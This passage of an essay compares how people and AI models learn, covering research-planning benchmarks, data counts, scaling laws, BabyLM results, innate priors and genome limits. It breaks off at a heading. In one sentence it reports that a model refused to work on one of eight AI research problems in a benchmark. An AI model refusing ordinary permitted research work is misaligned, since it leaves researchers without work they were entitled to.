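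The models' success with the ordinary alphabet needs the same scrutiny. That alphabet appears many times in their training data, so they may have learned that E comes two places after C without being able to use an arbitrary order. Lewis and Mitchell were right to vary the alphabet, even if the drop in scores does not fully support their conclusion.

### Planning experiments

Recent comparisons use much longer tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight new problems in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these problems secret but published a similar one, in which the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

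The experts and the models described each experiment to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the results without knowing whether a person or a model had designed the experiment. Using the same agent separates skill at designing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip and 120 hours in total.

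Jaffe and Sherburn divide the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score by the computing time the model needed to reach it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, this ratio was 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The figure is partly indirect, because they measured Opus 5.5 against an earlier model and converted the result into a comparison with people. They also compared final scores directly, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, so its final scores were only slightly better than the best expert's, but it reached good results sooner.

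Some conditions favoured the experts. They had 4 to 16 hours of paid time to read about the subject beforehand, and the model's average over its runs was compared with the best human attempt on each problem. Other conditions favoured the model. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 proposals per expert attempt, mostly for leaving out details, but only 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5. The rejections used no computing time, but they suggest that the experts found the format awkward. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

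The experts and Opus 5.5 had equal computing time, but an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary, and an average attempt by the model cost $282. The model might have done even better with the experts' budget.

The experts and models also worked differently. The strongest experts first measured how much the results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Concluding from this that models cannot invent anything would hold them to the kind of human standard Buckner warns about, one that people do not meet under the same conditions.

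TasteVal covers only part of research. Every problem came with a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. No experts attempted this version, so we can't tell from it whether people would have coped better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests an earlier stage of research, choosing what to work on, and reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that people wrote in the same fields, and finds that the agents fall well short of human research communities. The agents were better at finding a community's general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches the community later pursued.

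The two results are compatible, since a good experimenter may be poor at choosing problems. But the tests also use different standards. TasteVal scores the outcome of an experiment, while *IdeaTaste* scores how varied the proposals are and how closely they match what people did. A valuable idea that no person pursued would get no credit for agreement. Experts also sometimes disagree with one another. Anthropic built a test from pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77 per cent of the time, so a model that scored 77 per cent would match a typical researcher.

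### Reporting the human side

Papers that compare people with machines often describe the machine in great detail and the people only briefly. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) found that well-known claims of superhuman language ability relied on human scores with little information about who had taken the test. One claim about image classification relied on a single person.

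Cowley and colleagues recommend designing the test around the differences between human and machine abilities, giving both sides matching items, and following the normal practices of psychology. These include trying the test on a few people first and reporting how much participants vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, adds more specific requirements. The table applies the main points from both to TasteVal.

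| What to report | TasteVal |
|---|---|
| Number of people | 24, with at least two on each problem |
| Qualifications | Research experience related to the problem; recent work at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford |
| How the researchers found them | Not described |
| Resources and conditions | Same coding agent and time limits as the models; no help from AI in designing or interpreting experiments |
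| Differences from the machine's test | Paid reading time and the difference in cost, both described |
| Matching items | The same eight problems, except for the one that Opus 5.5 refused |
| Reason for using a different summary for people | None given for comparing the best human attempt with the model's average |
| Variation between people | Large, and shown in graphs, but left out of the main result's margin of error |

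The omission in the last row is the most serious. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval from 1.15 to 4.37 by repeatedly resampling the problems and the models' attempts, but they kept the experts' results fixed. Each problem had an average of three experts, so one unusually good or bad attempt could change the human standard considerably. A different group of 24 experts might have produced a result outside that interval.

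## Counting the data each learner has received

TasteVal gave the experts and the models equal computing time, but the two groups had already learned from very different amounts of data. An adult has heard and read a few hundred million words, while a large language model has trained on trillions. Critics of current AI often take this as proof that people are more sample-efficient, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of performance. The size of the human advantage depends on what we count as data and on whether the two learners have reached the same level.

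### Words and tokens

The usual calculation appears in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 11.7 million words a year and 210 million by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times the human figure.

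The human figure is rough but plausible. Patel's rate gives 58 million words by the age of five, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50 million. English text has more tokens than words, so converting the human figure to tokens would lower the ratio of machine to human data by about a quarter. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics (2025) calculates in *Brains over Bots* that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2,000 words an hour, that is about 1.1 trillion words, well below Patel's totals for current models.

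A bigger problem is that the two learners end up with different abilities. The model was trained on text about tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages, and it can answer questions in languages that most 18-year-olds have never heard. The 18-year-old, however, can cook and catch a bus. The ratio of 50,000 to a million compares only how much data each learner received. To compare sample efficiency, we would need to know how much data each takes to reach the same level at the same task.

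### What the senses add

Children also see, touch and move. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argued in 2024 that counting this experience reverses the comparison. LeCun assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A four-year-old has received 1,150 terabytes of data. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so the child has received about 58 times as much.

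LeCun's figure for each fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, compared with the 80 LeCun assumed. A second eye adds little, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. At this rate, one retina sends 72 terabytes in four years. Meta trained its Llama 4 Scout model on about 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes, so by this estimate the child has received slightly less data than the model.

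Patel counts tokens instead of bytes, and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory experience by adulthood. At LeCun's two bytes per token, the 72 terabytes received by age four would be 36 trillion tokens. Estimates of the same childhood therefore differ by a factor of hundreds, because neither unit measures what a learner can use. Someone who stares at a wall for ten minutes receives a great many bytes but learns almost nothing. Adding 200 billion sensory tokens to the human side reduces the ratio from between 50,000 and a million to between 50 and 1,000.

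Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so sensory data cannot be what makes people clever. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about people who are both deaf and blind, and recalls that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain. If so, a child blind from birth misses nearly all of the terabytes of data LeCun counts, yet still learns to talk, reason and make friends.

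This is a strong objection to explaining human learning by the sheer number of bytes received. It does not show that a child could learn from words alone, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around a room and hears what happens when a cup falls. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but the essay gives no count to support this. A deaf child of fluent signers may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

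A fair comparison that counts people's sensory data would also count the pictures and video that many leading models train on alongside text. Both totals would then be larger.

### Driving lessons

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to Patel, even counting 16 years of physical experience, the teenager has received at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. By 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. The table converts these distances into hours at an assumed 30 miles an hour.

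| Fleet | Hours of driving | Times 20 hours of lessons | Times 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 71 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million | 3,600 |

Counting the teenager's earlier life reduces both ratios nearly 5,000-fold. Patel's range then fits Tesla but is too high for Waymo.

Fleet mileage is also a poor measure of the data the companies needed. Cars drove many of those miles when the system already worked, and most miles are uneventful. On the other hand, Waymo trains on billions of simulated miles that the table leaves out. The standards for people and cars also differ, since no company could deploy a car that drove like a teenager after 20 hours of lessons.

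Byrnes agrees that comparing a person's driving lessons with a fleet's mileage is unfair, and proposes a comparison in which the machine also learns from other experience before its lessons. A learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours of driving lessons. Byrnes says that no existing program would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

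This argument is better than the mileage ratio, but it relies on what companies have not built, and they may have had other reasons for not building it. A network that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer, and a program that learned to drive in 30 hours might be much too large for that. One version of Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while leading language models have trillions.

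### Replayed and imagined experience

A learner can get more out of an experience by going over it again or by imagining what might have happened. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, does both. It learns to predict what each move in a video game will lead to, uses these predictions to try out moves before choosing one, and keeps re-analysing its old games as it improves.

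Wang and colleagues tested the system on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of real play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. Very high scores on a few games raised the average. The system beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. It did worst where rewards are rare and a player has to explore. In the detective game Private Eye, it scored 100, against about 70,000 for the human.

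If only real play counts, this is human-level sample efficiency on more than half the games. Byrnes objects to counting that way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, played about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People usually aren't taking in anything new while they replay a chess game in their heads, so imagined experience takes up part of the same lifetime as real experience.

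Byrnes is right that a comparison of how people and machines learn should include imagined games. But when real experience is expensive, as it is for a robot that breaks when it falls, the comparison should count real experience. His argument about lifetimes also applies less well to sleep, when the brain replays some of the day's events and would take in little new information anyway.

### Whether a larger model would close the gap

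Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given loss. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger, which might explain why people need less data.

We can test this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted

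L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same computation. At that point, making the model 1 per cent larger and its training data 1 per cent smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

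α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they add up to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to fill the whole of that sum without raising the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that the unlimited model needs, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

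E, A and B cancel out, so the saving depends only on the two exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the formula in 2024 and corrected the published values. The last column applies the same method to a model with 20 times the parameters, to match the estimate for the brain.

| Constants | α | β | Data saving, unlimited parameters | Data saving, 20 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
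| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times | 4.1 times |

Patel says unlimited parameters would give a saving of about 10 times. This is close, as the saving would be about 8 times, reducing a ratio of 50,000 to about 6,000. Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

The derivation assumes a compute-optimal model, but developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Take a model with a tenth of the optimal number of parameters and ten times the optimal data. Its size term is a much larger part of its loss, so unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 200 with the published constants, or 160 with the corrected ones. Part of that saving comes from undoing the decision to train a small model for so long. Still, Patel's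 figure of 10 does not apply to every model behind the ratio of 50,000.

The formula also describes one way of training, in which the model sees each piece of text about once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to the ones in a fixed collection. Adding these to the training data gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement on test questions that 20 times as much original text would have given. Developers have had little reason to use such methods while new text was plentiful. So people could be on a different curve because of how they learn from each example, and networks trained in other ways might move to a better curve too.

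The derivation also assumes that equal loss means equal ability. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, but people are still better at much else, so we cannot place a person on the Chinchilla curve. The derivation is good evidence that enlarging compute-optimal models of the same kind would not save much data, but it does not show how far those models are from people.

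### Models with a child's share of language

A more direct approach is to give a model roughly as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank, who says toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. He says GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be "a nonsense generator" if trained on 30 million words. The report draws on interviews in *MIT Technology Review* rather than a new experiment, but researchers have been running relevant experiments since 2023.

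The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. One of its main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues compiled the results:

| Learner | Words of training | BLiMP score |
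|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One person, on average | – | About 90% |
| Twenty people's answers combined | – | 96% |

On this test the best small model comes within a few points of a typical adult, despite having received less language. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These results are compatible with Frank's remark, because choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than producing a sensible one.

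The small models did less well on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, where they scored well below both Llama and people. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 65 per cent on a test of rarer constructions after training on 10 million words, and did little better than chance at judging how questions are formed, even with more data. In the 100-million-word track, none of the 2025 entries beat the previous year's winning design.

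Even the 86 per cent is hard to interpret. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. The 100-million-word limit does not include the larger model's own training text, although GPT-BERT presumably acquired some of what that model had learned. A parent's speech also reflects what the parent has read, so the comparison with children is not straightforward here either.

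Bazin and colleagues also object to repetition. Models in the challenge can go over the same text many times, but a child hears each conversation once. The organisers replied that people can go on learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues say the organisers did not justify this claim. Since 2025, the organisers have limited total exposure to ten times the size of the collection. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry to the fourth challenge, confirms that the limit still applies. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announce a new track that includes Dutch and Chinese.

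The kind of text seems to matter little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may use something in speech that the models miss, such as who is talking. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who helped to organise the challenge, conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized data set, but not yet in ways that are plausible for a child. That seems fair for common points of grammar, but the results on question formation show that it does not hold for all of syntax.

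Text leaves out what a child sees and hears. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match video frames with the words spoken at that moment, then tested it by giving it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures to choose from. The network was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, after training on about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. So a network with no built-in knowledge of language can learn to link words to objects from very little data. But the test covered only 22 words, all for visible things, and a two-year-old can also use words to ask for things.

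In November 2026 Uri Hasson of Princeton University and colleagues published a study in *Science* that used far more of each child's experience. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) explains the method in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, an article in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*. Hasson's team had audio recordings from the first thousand days of eight children's lives and trained a separate model on each child's recordings. Each model started with no knowledge of language, received the sound in 20-millisecond pieces, and learned to predict what came next. It went through the days in order and processed each day's recordings again at the end of that day, to imitate what sleep does for memory.

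The models took about a simulated year to recognise the sounds of English, then built a vocabulary of several thousand words at almost the same pace as children. Models learned far fewer words if they received only part of the recordings, or if they received plenty of speech but had no nightly replay.

This largely removes the gap of 50,000 to a million for learning to recognise words, because the model and the child received the same speech. It also gives some support to the BabyLM organisers' view that learners can benefit from going over old experience, although a benefit to the models does not prove that children's brains go over old experience too. Recognising several thousand words is only one part of what a child of nearly three can do with language.

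### Learning everything and learning one more thing

Total sample efficiency depends on all the data a learner needs from the start, while marginal sample efficiency depends only on the data it needs to learn one more thing. A language model that translates a fourth Welsh word after seeing three examples has very poor total efficiency, because it first trained on trillions of tokens, but its marginal efficiency may be excellent.

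With current methods, models need a large amount of training data before they can learn quickly from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that models in the BabyLM Challenge could not learn reliably from examples in the prompt. They cite earlier work showing that induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier pattern and continue it, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel's figure for a whole childhood.

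Some people excuse the amount of data used in pretraining by saying that pretraining stands in for evolution. Patel replies that this would not explain why models still need so much data afterwards. By Patel's account, a model, unlike an educated person, needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. AI companies pay hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes, even for jobs such as tidying up Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

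This is good evidence about further training, but models learn much faster in context. A leading model can read the manual for an unfamiliar programming library once and then use the library correctly. After Patel's essay, GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is further evidence against a general claim that marginal learning is inefficient. The companies' experts may also have a different purpose from a professor. They are there to make a model reliable across a whole profession, whereas a student who has finished one course is still a beginner.

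But the model that read the manual will not retain anything from it for the next conversation unless the software around it has saved notes, and its context can hold only a limited amount at once. A programmer who learns a new language this month can build on it next month. Further training would give a model lasting knowledge, but it usually takes many more examples than in-context learning, which is fast but temporary. People can learn from few examples and keep the result, so Patel's criticism still holds on that point.

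A fair test of marginal efficiency could use a programming language invented for the purpose. Programmers and models would get the same manual and the same few exercises, take a test that afternoon, and take another a month later without the manual. The models could train further in between, but only on material the programmers had seen.

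## What people inherit before learning begins

Evolution partly organises people's brains before they are born. Programmers learning an invented language from its manual would therefore start with something that a count of the words they have read leaves out. If this inheritance explains why people learn quickly, then much of the apparent difference in learning ability between people and machines is a difference in starting points.

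### Newborn brains

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it is born, before either has had time to learn much. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

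Inheritance also prepares animals to learn. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, begin to respond to particular places. The tendency to map places this way is innate, but each rat has to learn its own surroundings. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn to recognise individuals. According to Zador, animals inherit what stays constant between generations and learn what changes. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but not the location of the local grove.

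On this view, evolution is an outer loop that shapes what each generation of animals starts with, and learning is an inner loop that takes place within one animal's life. When an artificial network starts with random connections, training has to do the work of both loops. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

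### Core knowledge in infants

Human babies are much more helpless than colts, but they seem to start with some expectations about the world. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, reports evidence for six systems of core knowledge, each with its own domain, such as objects, agents, number or space. These systems appear early in infancy, work automatically and guide later learning. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, babies expect objects to be solid and permanent, and agents to pursue their goals efficiently.

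Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things, as in the experiments with floating objects. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes the usual method, in which experimenters repeat a scene until the baby loses interest, then change one thing, such as having one object pass through another. A longer look at the changed scene does not by itself show that the baby has a concept of solidity.

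An ability that appears early may still be learned, since a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours awake. Animals are better for testing this because experimenters can control everything they see from birth. *Are prime numbers special?* notes that newly hatched chicks share some of the abilities found in human infants. The evidence from chicks and from the monkeys that preferred faces makes it likely that babies inherit at least some of their expectations, but not that they inherit all six systems in the form Spelke describes.

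### A fair starting point for a machine

If Zador and Spelke are right, comparing a person with an untrained network puts the network at an unfair disadvantage. The nearest engineering equivalent to inheritance is transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. For example, a network that has learned to tell elephants from giraffes may learn to tell trees from cars more quickly than an untrained one.

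Transfer learning usually passes on most or all of a network's connections, but parents pass on much less to their children. A machine comparable to a newborn would therefore start with general structure, such as an expectation that objects persist, but without detailed knowledge of elephants. The data used to find that structure would count as evolution's experience, and only later data would count as the machine's own.

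A language model is hard to fit into this scheme. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that pretraining is an attempt to play the role of both evolution and childhood. The same text teaches a model what a sentence is and what the capital of France is, so we can't easily assign some of the tokens to evolution and the rest to childhood. A pretrained model is easier to compare with an educated adult than with a baby. Researchers should avoid comparing an adult with an untrained network, a comparison that was common in research on video games.

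### A video game with the clues removed

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much adults rely on what they already know. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed its appearance or controls but kept its underlying structure and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people recruited online played each version. The players knew they had to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but nobody told them the goal.

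| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
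| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen sideways, so that things fell across it, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

The most useful knowledge was very general. Hiding which things were objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were, because they no longer knew where to explore. When nothing looked alike, they could not apply what they had learned about one ladder to the next. Players used more specific knowledge to decide what to do with the objects. Nearly everyone who could see a key and a door went to the key first, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

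With all the visual cues removed, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average finishing time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since it leaves out the players who gave up.

The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested a machine agent on a smaller one. The agent learned by trial and error, with an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the small game, and 6,500 when its pictures gave no clues. The agent needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the objects or what they were for did not slow it, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional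 network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture and so gave the agent one useful prior.

Removing the clues cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the hardest version of the full game, they would have needed less than a hundredth of the agent's key presses. The rest of the advantage need not have come from a better learning method, because the players still knew that games have goals, that things fall and that the left arrow usually means left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

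The experiment also can't separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge, and some knowledge, such as the idea that keys open doors, has to be learned. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies seem to distinguish objects by about two months and to group similar things by three to five months, but learn to tell a safe step from a cliff only at around 18 months. The knowledge that appears earliest was also the most useful in the game. This is consistent with people inheriting that early knowledge, though even two-month-olds have had some experience to learn from.

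Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Building the assumptions into a machine

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave knowledge to a machine instead of taking it away from people. Their agent, EMPA, starts with the assumption that a game contains kinds of objects, that some objects may chase or avoid others, that things change through contact, and that a player wins or loses when the last object of some kind disappears. It has to learn which rules apply in a particular game. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6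 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules.

EMPA gives the same prior probability to every set of rules its assumptions allow, then rejects those that conflict with its observations. It can learn from equal priors because its assumptions already exclude most rules. It then plans ways to touch objects whose effects it has not yet learned, and once it has learned how to win, it plans a route to the goal.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. All objects were coloured blocks, so their appearance did not reveal their function. The measure of learning efficiency was

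(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on about two-thirds of all 90. DDQN, a standard trial-and-error program without these assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels within 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the others.

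A machine with suitable assumptions can therefore learn some games as fast as a person without any pretraining. But the games suited EMPA unusually well. It described their rules in a subset of the language the games were written in, and it received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to find these on the screen. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fitted its assumptions less closely.

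EMPA's success depended on how it collected evidence as well as on its prior knowledge. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves, it failed many games, even though it could still represent the same objects and rules.

### How much a genome can hold

People might inherit even more than EMPA did, but their genome limits how much information evolution could pass on. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes and says this is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. The true figure is smaller still. The genome has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record:

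3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750 million bytes, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Patel counts a full byte for each base. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 5 terabytes, about 6,700 times as much as the genome. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system.

Zador makes a similar calculation for the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells and 10¹⁴ connections between them. Specifying which cell a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. A person therefore cannot inherit a complete wiring diagram, although a worm with 302 nerve cells could.

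This rules out the idea that evolution stored a list of trained connection strengths in our genes, but we could still inherit a strong prior, because a short rule can specify a very large network. Suppose a network layer has 10,000 inputs, one for each point in a picture, and 10,000 outputs. If every input has its own connection to every output, the layer needs 100 million weights. If the layer instead applies the same three-by-three pattern detector everywhere, it needs only nine. That rule fits in a sentence, and it builds in the useful assumption that a thing looks the same wherever it appears.

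Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a network can inherit through a compact description of its connections. They trained a large network together with a much smaller one that acts as its genome. Given labels for any two units of the large network, the small network computes the strength of the connection between them. For recognising handwritten digits, a genome of 1,973 parameters generated a network of 636,010. This network was 94 per cent accurate before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network. With a genome about a third as large, accuracy was 79 per cent.

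Inherited skill did not always speed up learning. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network generated from a compressed genome started at 76 per cent accuracy instead of 10, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had been trained to that level. The genome did help with a related task, recognising house numbers, where it worked as well as copying all the original connections. But a genome made for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes.

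These results weaken the genome objection considerably, though they don't settle how much people inherit. The strongest compression Shuvaev and colleagues report was about 3,500-fold, but the brain would need about 600,000-fold. They also let each trained network rewrite the genome directly, which animals cannot do. Evolution had to rely on which individuals survived and reproduced, but it had hundreds of millions of years.

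### Inherited rewards

Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and loss functions for learning, even if it could not store what a brain learns. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that loss and reward functions may be the most neglected part of the explanation. Pretraining uses a single simple loss, but Marblestone suspects that evolution built many, for different parts of the brain and stages of childhood, which together act as a curriculum.

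A genome cannot list everything a person should fear or want. Marblestone draws on Steven Byrnes's theory that the brain has two systems. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that the learning system starts out much like an untrained network, while a mostly hardwired steering system supplies goals and rewards.

Suppose the steering system makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Part of the learning system then learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows. Because this part can use learned concepts, the word "spider" may eventually be enough to cause alarm. The genome needs to specify only a crude detector and an instruction to predict its response, yet the person ends up reacting to words that did not exist when the detector evolved.

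Sutskever thinks emotions may act like the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can realise that the last move was a mistake before the game ends. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This suggests that emotions help people make decisions, although one remembered case is little evidence about how fast people learn.

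Machine experiments give some support to the idea of built-in rewards. A 2026 essay on sample efficiency, to which Byrnes replied, cites Agent57, a program that used rewards for novelty to help it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection. Earlier programs had failed at some of these games because points were rare. But Dubey's agent also had a reward for curiosity and still needed 4 million key presses. According to the same essay, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain most of the human advantage, and expects the main cause to be a learning method that AI researchers have not yet found.

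### Mathematics and coding

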